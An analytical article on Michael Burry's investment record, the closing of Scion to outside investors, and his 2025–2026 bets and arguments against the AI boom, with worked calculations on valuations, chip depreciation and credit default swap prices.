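It is unclear whether Burry made money on his bet against Tesla, because his purchase and sale dates are unknown. Scion's puts covered $731.0 million of shares at the end of June 2021. S&P Global (2021) reported that Scion had dropped them by the end of September, a quarter in which Tesla rose 14.1%. Burry told CNBC that the position had only been a trade. He could have profited, since Tesla fell by more than a third between January and May.

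His warnings in June 2021 were the most successful of the group. Fortune (2022) credited him with foreseeing the fall in the total value of cryptocurrencies from about $3 trillion to $850 billion. That slightly overstates his success, because the total was only about $1.5 trillion when he gave the warnings and did not peak until November. Someone who sold bitcoin in June missed a large gain, but a year later was still far better off than someone who had held it.

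The 1,862 forecast came from a simple comparison, which TradingView's *Michael Burry's Target SPX Price?* reproduces. The S&P 500's low in 2009 was 13% below its low in 2002, which was itself 17% below the low of 1998. The low of the mid-1970s was 10% below that of 1970. Burry took 15% off the low of March 2020:

$$0.85 \times 2{,}192 \approx 1{,}863$$

Three past cases are weak evidence for predicting that the stock market will lose half its value, and unlike Burry's mortgage forecast, this one had no date.

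At the end of June 2022, Burry wrote that the market was "maybe halfway there". Fortune (2022) calculated that another fall of the same size could take the index to 2,800. By November, Fortune was describing 2,800 as Burry's own warning and saying it had not come true.

Writers have treated Burry's "Sell" post in much the same way. In November 2025, MoneyShow noted that markets had risen 78% since that post. But Burry wrote "I was wrong to say sell" on March 30, 2023, when the S&P 500 was slightly lower than on the day of the first post, so anyone who followed both posts lost almost nothing.

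### Returns

Scion's actual returns are not public. Economist Writing Every Day's *"Big Short" Michael Burry Closes Scion Hedge Fund* could not find them, but concluded from sites that analyze the filings that Burry had probably beaten the S&P 500 over the previous three years and roughly tied the Nasdaq-100.

Sure Dividend, an investment-research site, published the most flattering figure, which CNN repeated in August 2023. It calculated that an investor who copied Scion's filings from May 2020 to May 2023 would have earned 56% a year, against about 12% for the S&P 500. A year later, Sismanis (2024) gave the site's figure for May 2021 to May 2024 as 20.0% a year, against 9.9% for the index. Over three years, $100 grows to $380 at 56% a year and to $173 at 20%. The two periods share two years, so the difference comes from replacing the year to May 2021 with the year to May 2024. Even if the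 copied portfolio earned nothing in the later year, it must have more than doubled in the earlier one.

GameStop may explain part of that. Scion sold its shares before the squeeze, but the filings did not show this until February 2021. An investor who copied the filings, buying after the November one and selling after the February one, would have held GameStop as it rose from about $12 to about $50, and earned more on it than Burry did. Sismanis warns against treating the performance of the filings as the fund's own.

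### False alarms or misread trades

Critics say Burry was right about housing and has been predicting the next crash ever since. InvestmentNews' *Back off, Burry!* (2023) quoted one who called his 2023 bet "carnival barking". *Folly of Forecasts, Big Short Edition* (2023) reprinted a tally by Adam Khoo, a trading teacher, in which the S&P 500 rose 11% in the year after a warning in December 2015, 19% after one in May 2017 and 72% after Burry revealed a bearish bet in March 2020.

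The tally is less damning than it looks. The index actually rose about 12% in the year after May 2017. A gain of 72% is possible only if the count starts almost exactly at the bottom of the pandemic crash, when a bearish bet already in place would have been making money. Stocks also rise in roughly three years out of four, so anyone who gives frequent warnings will collect a list like this. But frequent warnings will also sometimes be right, so Burry's occasional successes, such as 2021, prove little.

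The filings partly support a more sympathetic view, that reporters mistook hedges and brief trades for forecasts. Burry held the Tesla and index puts for months, and Scion repeatedly warned that its puts might protect other holdings. In Advisor Perspectives' *Does Mr. Big Short Really Get Value Investing… or AI?* (2025), the Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren faulted Burry for closing out of the Chinese internet company Alibaba in early 2025, a year when the shares gained over 80%. He did sell his US-listed shares, but Alibaba also trades in Hong Kong, and he could have held shares there. According to the note in PortfolioSavvy's *Scion Asset Management, LLC* (2025), the puts in the filing that showed the sale might hedge long positions that the form could not include. By June Scion held options to buy 250,000 of the US-listed shares. Ren may be right that Burry lacked conviction, but the filing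 cannot establish it.

The sympathetic view fits the trades much better than the forecasts. Burry himself gave the figure of 1,862 and warned of the "mother of all crashes". He sometimes acted on his pessimism, as in the second quarter of 2022, when he sold every US share on Scion's list and bought just one new one, a private-prison company. The Wealth Advisor (2023) judged his economic forecasts for 2023 right on falling inflation and wrong on a recession. His public record after 2008 is poor on the direction of the whole stock market, the subject on which he drew the most attention.

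### Closing to outside investors

The SEC's database showed Scion's registration as terminated from November 10, 2025. A letter to investors dated October 27 was already circulating online. Reuters' *Michael Burry of 'Big Short' fame deregisters Scion Asset Management* quotes the letter, in which Burry wrote that he would return their capital by the end of the year, apart from a small amount held back for audit and tax. He explained that his estimate of securities' value "has not been for some time, in sync with the markets". *’Big Short’ Michael Burry de-registers Scion Asset Management* (2025) noted that the letter's authenticity was still unconfirmed.

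Burry soon confirmed that he would no longer run a fund for outsiders, but he corrected the headlines by saying that the firm itself would continue, according to *Michael Burry Sets Record Straight* (Shanthi M, 2025). He gave another reason when he launched his newsletter later that month, saying that the rules for professional money managers had kept him from speaking freely. The letter gave no figures for the fund's returns, though weak returns are the usual reason for closing a fund, and a manager out of sync with a rising market may well have had them.

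Deregistering does not by itself end a firm's duty to file Form 13F, which also applies to unregistered firms with $100 million or more in listed securities. But people who invest only for their own account are exempt, and HoldingsIntel shows no holdings from Scion after the third quarter of 2025. Since then the public has had to rely on Burry's own descriptions of his trades.

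## Burry on the AI boom, 2025–2026

On October 30, 2025, three days after the date on Scion's letter to its investors, Burry posted on X for the first time in more than two years. He wrote that sometimes we see bubbles, and sometimes the only winning move is not to play. Scion already held puts on Nvidia and Palantir, which its quarterly filing disclosed on November 3. The next day Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told CNBC that Burry was betting against the two companies making all the money, and called the idea crazy.

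On November 10 Burry criticized the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. He accused them of overstating their profits by assuming that AI chips would last longer than they do. On November 23 he launched a newsletter called Cassandra Unchained on the publishing platform Substack. Cassandra was the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed, and "Unchained" refers to the fund rules that he said had kept him from speaking openly. Economist Writing Every Day's *Michael Burry's New Venture Is Substack "Cassandra Unchained"* gives the price as $39 a month or $379 a year, and a reported 26,000 subscribers within days.

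### Nvidia as the new Cisco

Burry called his first post "The Cardinal Sign of a Bubble: Supply-Side Gluttony". In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers could use, and Cisco sold them the equipment that directed the traffic. Cisco's shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000, making it the most valuable company in the world at about $560 billion, and then fell by more than 80%. As Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*, Burry thinks Nvidia has taken Cisco's place, and Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle have taken that of the telecom companies.

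The comparison with Cisco can hold even if Nvidia is neither a fraud nor a failure. Cisco stayed profitable after the dot-com crash, as *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* points out, but its shares did not return to their peak until December 2025.

The usual objection is that Nvidia's shares are much cheaper than Cisco's were. Cisco earned about $2.7 billion in its 2000 financial year, and Nvidia earned about $99 billion in the four quarters to October 2025, when its market value was roughly $5 trillion. In billions of dollars, the ratios of value to profit are

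$$\text{Cisco: } \frac{560}{2.7} \approx 210 \qquad\qquad \text{Nvidia: } \frac{5{,}000}{99} \approx 50$$

This is a real difference, but it assumes that Nvidia's profit will last. Burry had made this point about the truck maker Paccar in 2000, when the stock looked cheap because the truck cycle was at its top. If Nvidia's customers have overbuilt and its profit drops by three-quarters, someone who paid $5 trillion will have paid about 200 times earnings after all. (Palantir looked more like Cisco from the start. It traded at 148 times its past year's earnings in August 2026.)

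The cloud companies also answer that customers have already signed for the capacity. Oracle reported $638 billion of contracted work that it had not yet delivered (Moadel, 2026, *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008*), but it will collect that money only if its customers can pay. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle. OpenAI was losing money and would have to raise much of that from investors.

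Burry replied in August 2026 that a growing share of Nvidia's future revenue was "majority financed in a circular arrangement", in which Nvidia invests in an AI company, which rents computing from a cloud company, which buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI in September 2025 and up to $10 billion that November to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Fox Business that the company had not yet paid anything out and that the investments were a "tiny percentage" of its revenue. The pledges together came to more than half of Nvidia's revenue over the previous year, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's description of their size, even if Nvidia would pay them over several years. Still, the largest hyperscalers paid for most of their chips in 2025 from their own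 profits. Burry's claim is about future revenue, so nobody can check it yet.

### How long does a chip last?

Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years the asset is expected to be useful. Suppose a company buys $6 billion of chips. If it expects them to last three years, it deducts $2 billion a year from its profit. If it expects six, it deducts only $1 billion a year, so its profit for each of the first three years is $1 billion higher, even though it has spent the same cash.

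The effect builds up when the company buys new chips every year. The table assumes it spends $6 billion a year on them. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation over three years | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Depreciation over six years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Extra profit from the longer life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

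If purchases stay steady, the extra profit is gone by the sixth year. It lasts longer if spending keeps growing, so assuming a long chip life inflates profits most during a boom. If the chips are worthless after three years, the company will eventually have to write off the cost it has not yet deducted.

In his November 10 post, Burry estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028, he wrote, Oracle would be overstating its profit by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%. He called the practice one of the more common frauds of the modern era. That was too strong, since the companies disclose the useful lives they assume for their equipment and their auditors review them. He also wrote that all the hyperscalers had lengthened those lives, although Amazon had cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025. But Amazon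 attributed the cut to the speed of AI development, which is close to Burry's own reasoning.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, responded on the company's earnings call that chips it had shipped six years earlier were still fully in use, thanks to improvements in its CUDA software. A few days later, Nvidia made a similar case in a memo to analysts, adding that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they last in practice. Burry replied that a chip can be in use without creating much value. He is right, since an old chip might run all day and earn barely more than the cost of its electricity, particularly if a newer one does the same work for much less. The relevant measure is the rent old chips bring in after running costs, but neither Kress nor Burry gave figures for it.

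Nvidia's defense also has a drawback for the company, because customers would need to replace chips that last six years half as often as chips that last three.

### Stock pay and paying customers

By March 2026, Burry had written two essays criticizing Palantir, one titled "Palantir, An Accounting". He argues in part that the company undercounts what it pays its staff in shares. Standard accounting records these shares as an expense at their value on the day the company grants them. If the share price then triples, existing shareholders give up three times as much, or the company spends three times as much buying back shares to keep the total number constant. Burry wants to count this larger amount.

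Palantir's preferred measure of profit excludes the cost of stock pay. In 2024 its adjusted operating profit was $1.13 billion, but under standard accounting, which deducts stock pay and the payroll taxes on it, the figure was $310 million. Palantir's profits have grown quickly since then, so excluding stock pay distorts the measure less than it did, though Burry's adjustment would deduct more than standard accounting does.

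He made the same calculation for Nvidia, writing that it had spent $112.5 billion on its own shares since 2018. Nvidia replied in a memo that the figure was $91 billion and that he had wrongly included taxes on employees' shares. The correction is fair for buybacks, but Nvidia pays those taxes in cash and issues fewer shares in return, so they are arguably a cost of stock pay too.

Burry also thinks most people will not pay for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. So far he is right. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it. But companies pay too, so the business could still work. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, announced in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, about 14 times the rate at the beginning of 2025.

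Burry raised his doubts about business customers in a written discussion that Substack published in January 2026. He retold Warren Buffett's story about a department store that had to install an escalator because the store across the street had one. Neither store gained from the expense, and Burry expected most uses of AI to turn out the same way. The company that sold the escalators presumably did well, however, so the story is a better reason to doubt the profits of companies that adopt AI than the revenue of those that sell it.

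### A forecast without a date

In November 2025 Burry also argued that in past investment booms, share prices peaked before investment did. The Nasdaq, for example, peaked in March 2000, while spending on technology kept rising for most of that year. If he is right, share prices could fall even while companies plan record spending.

In 2005 Burry could estimate when the trouble would start from the dates on which mortgage payments would jump, but he had nothing similar for AI. The Nasdaq-100 did not reach its 2026 high until October 6, almost eleven months later, and a fund of chip companies had gained 74% in the year to August 21. Share prices then fell while Oracle was still planning to invest $70 billion in its 2027 financial year. This fits Burry's pattern so far, but the pattern will hold only if spending falls later.

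The wait exposed him to ridicule. In *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026*, Burry (2026) wrote that he had become "the boy who cried wolf", and pointed out that the wolf does come at the end of the story. That is limited comfort for an investor holding puts, which can expire before a decline comes.

### The bets of 2026

In January 2026 Burry disclosed that he owned puts on Oracle and had shorted its shares in the previous six months. He said he did not understand why the company was borrowing so heavily to build data centers, and suggested that ego might be the reason. In June he compared the rise in chip shares to the dot-com bubble and announced short positions in Nvidia and others.

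Prior (2026) reports in *Michael Burry Buys (NASDAQ: NVDA) Calls As A Hedge* that by late August Burry had added to his bets against Oracle, Palantir, Nebius (which rents out AI computing) and Caterpillar, whose generators power data centers. Burry also bought call options on Nvidia, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, to protect himself in case its results sent the shares up.

By August 21 Burry's targets from the previous autumn had either fallen little or risen. Palantir traded at $180.20, about 1% below its price at the end of September 2025, and Nvidia at $214.87, up 15%. He could have made money on these two only by trading the swings in between or by picking different options. Oracle was a better choice, with its shares down 44% for 2026 by the end of November.

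### The autumn sell-off

In October Burry moved most of his bets against single companies into puts on the Nasdaq-100 and on the chip fund. *'Big Short' Investor Drops Nasdaq Bear Bet in 2 Weeks* (The Korea Daily, 2026) and *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026) describe what he did next. Reports of some of the late-November trades come from an account called @burrytracker, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 quoted in *"大空头"Burry最新持仓* (2026).

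| 2026 | Burry's trades | The market |
|---|---|---|
| November 5 | Sold a quarter of his chip-fund puts | – |
| November 12 | Doubled his Nasdaq-100 puts and bought back chip-fund puts | Index rebounding from 27,000 |
| November 20 | Bought Nvidia calls | Nvidia's shares plunging |
| By November 24 | Sold 75% of his Nvidia puts, all his chip-fund puts and half his Nasdaq-100 puts | – |
| November 25 | Sold the rest of his Nasdaq-100 puts | Index briefly 20% below its October high |

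The Nasdaq-100 puts he bought on November 12 had a strike about 20% below the index. They did not expire for months, so he could sell them at a profit after a fall of less than 20%, especially as puts become more expensive when investors are nervous. On November 13, a fund that tracks the index was 10.5% below its October 6 close, so the index fell by roughly another tenth before its low on November 25. Burry very probably made money on these puts, and more on any he had bought near the October high.

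The Nvidia calls did well too. In mid-November Burry told Nvidia's shareholders to "Get out" and warned that its margins might fall. He bought the calls within days, when the shares plunged during a leadership crisis in which Huang was absent for 11 days. By November 25 the calls had doubled. Burry still expected Nvidia to fall in the long run, and 第一财经's *Michael Burry清仓纳指100看跌头寸* (2026) reports that he planned to short it again near $200, once investors were optimistic.

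He now described himself as "temporarily almost entirely long", meaning that nearly all his positions would gain if prices rose. He kept puts on Palantir and the insurer MetLife. Many of his shares were in out-of-favor companies, including Adobe, PayPal and Lululemon. About a quarter of the portfolio was in cash, much of it from profits on the puts, according to 金融界's *"大空头"突然转向* (2026). These reports don't include a total for the year or the amount he had lost on puts while chip shares were rising.

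Burry had not changed his mind about AI. On November 26 and again on November 29 he urged his followers to read "Mark to Swap", an essay by a former bank analyst about the debts of AI companies, which Ehsan (2026) describes in *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long*. The evidence in it came from credit default swaps, the contracts that Burry had used against mortgage bonds. In mid-November five-year cover on Oracle's debt cost 3.16% a year, compared with 0.76% a year earlier. If lenders get back 40% of their money after a default, which is the usual assumption, that price implies a chance of default within five years of

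$$1 - e^{-5 \times 0.0316/0.6} \approx 23\%$$

For CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI computing, cover cost 11.45% a year, which implies a 61% chance of default. Both companies' figures are probably too high as forecasts, because sellers of cover charge extra for taking the risk. The price of cover matters even if neither company defaults, because lenders look at it when they set the interest on new loans. A developer that cannot borrow cheaply may not build the next data center or buy the chips for it. Burry's first newsletter post had compared the boom to 2000, and the essay described one way the boom could end.

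### A newsletter instead of filings

The newsletter is first-hand and much faster than Form 13F, but it is mostly behind a paywall. The free part of Burry's March 3, 2026 post, for instance, stops just as he promises to share an indicator he tracks. Most people therefore learn about his trades from journalists or from accounts such as @burrytracker. The account reported that he had sold half his Nasdaq-100 puts, which agrees with what Burry wrote the next day. But around the end of November it linked him to bets against ten companies, including Apple, Costco and JPMorgan Chase, and EconoTimes' *Unverified Account Claim Links Michael Burry to Bearish Positions in 10 Stocks* could not confirm the claim.

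Even paying subscribers have only Burry's word for his positions, as Tiarsmith noted about the November trades. He could leave out a losing trade without readers knowing. There is no sign that he has, and he reports changes of mind that make him look inconsistent. But without the sizes and prices of all his trades, readers cannot work out his returns.

He also has a financial interest in his opinions. Reletter lists tens of thousands of paid subscribers for his Substack newsletter, *Cassandra Unchained*, and even 10,000 paying the annual price would bring in about $3.8 million a year before Substack's cut. Burry is a senior adviser to Minerva Investment Management, a fund that specializes in short selling. When he holds puts, he gains if his warnings help push prices down. He nevertheless announced in November that he had turned mostly bullish, though by then he owned shares that would gain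 if others followed him.

### Economics or safety?

Nearly all of Burry's public criticism of AI is about money. In the January discussion with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others, he said catastrophic risks from AI did not worry him much. He said he had grown up during the Cold War, when the world might have blown up at any moment, and he expected people to adapt.

He sounded more alarmed in the autumn. Burry wrote in a post that for the benefit of humanity the stock market should "tank hard", so that OpenAI and Anthropic could not sell shares to the public (TechSpot, *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash*, 2026). He agreed with another user who suggested that the market should fall so that "Skynet can't IPO", a reference to the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. But in his own follow-up posts, he said he wanted a crash because the two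 companies would absorb trillions of dollars of capital and destroy it.
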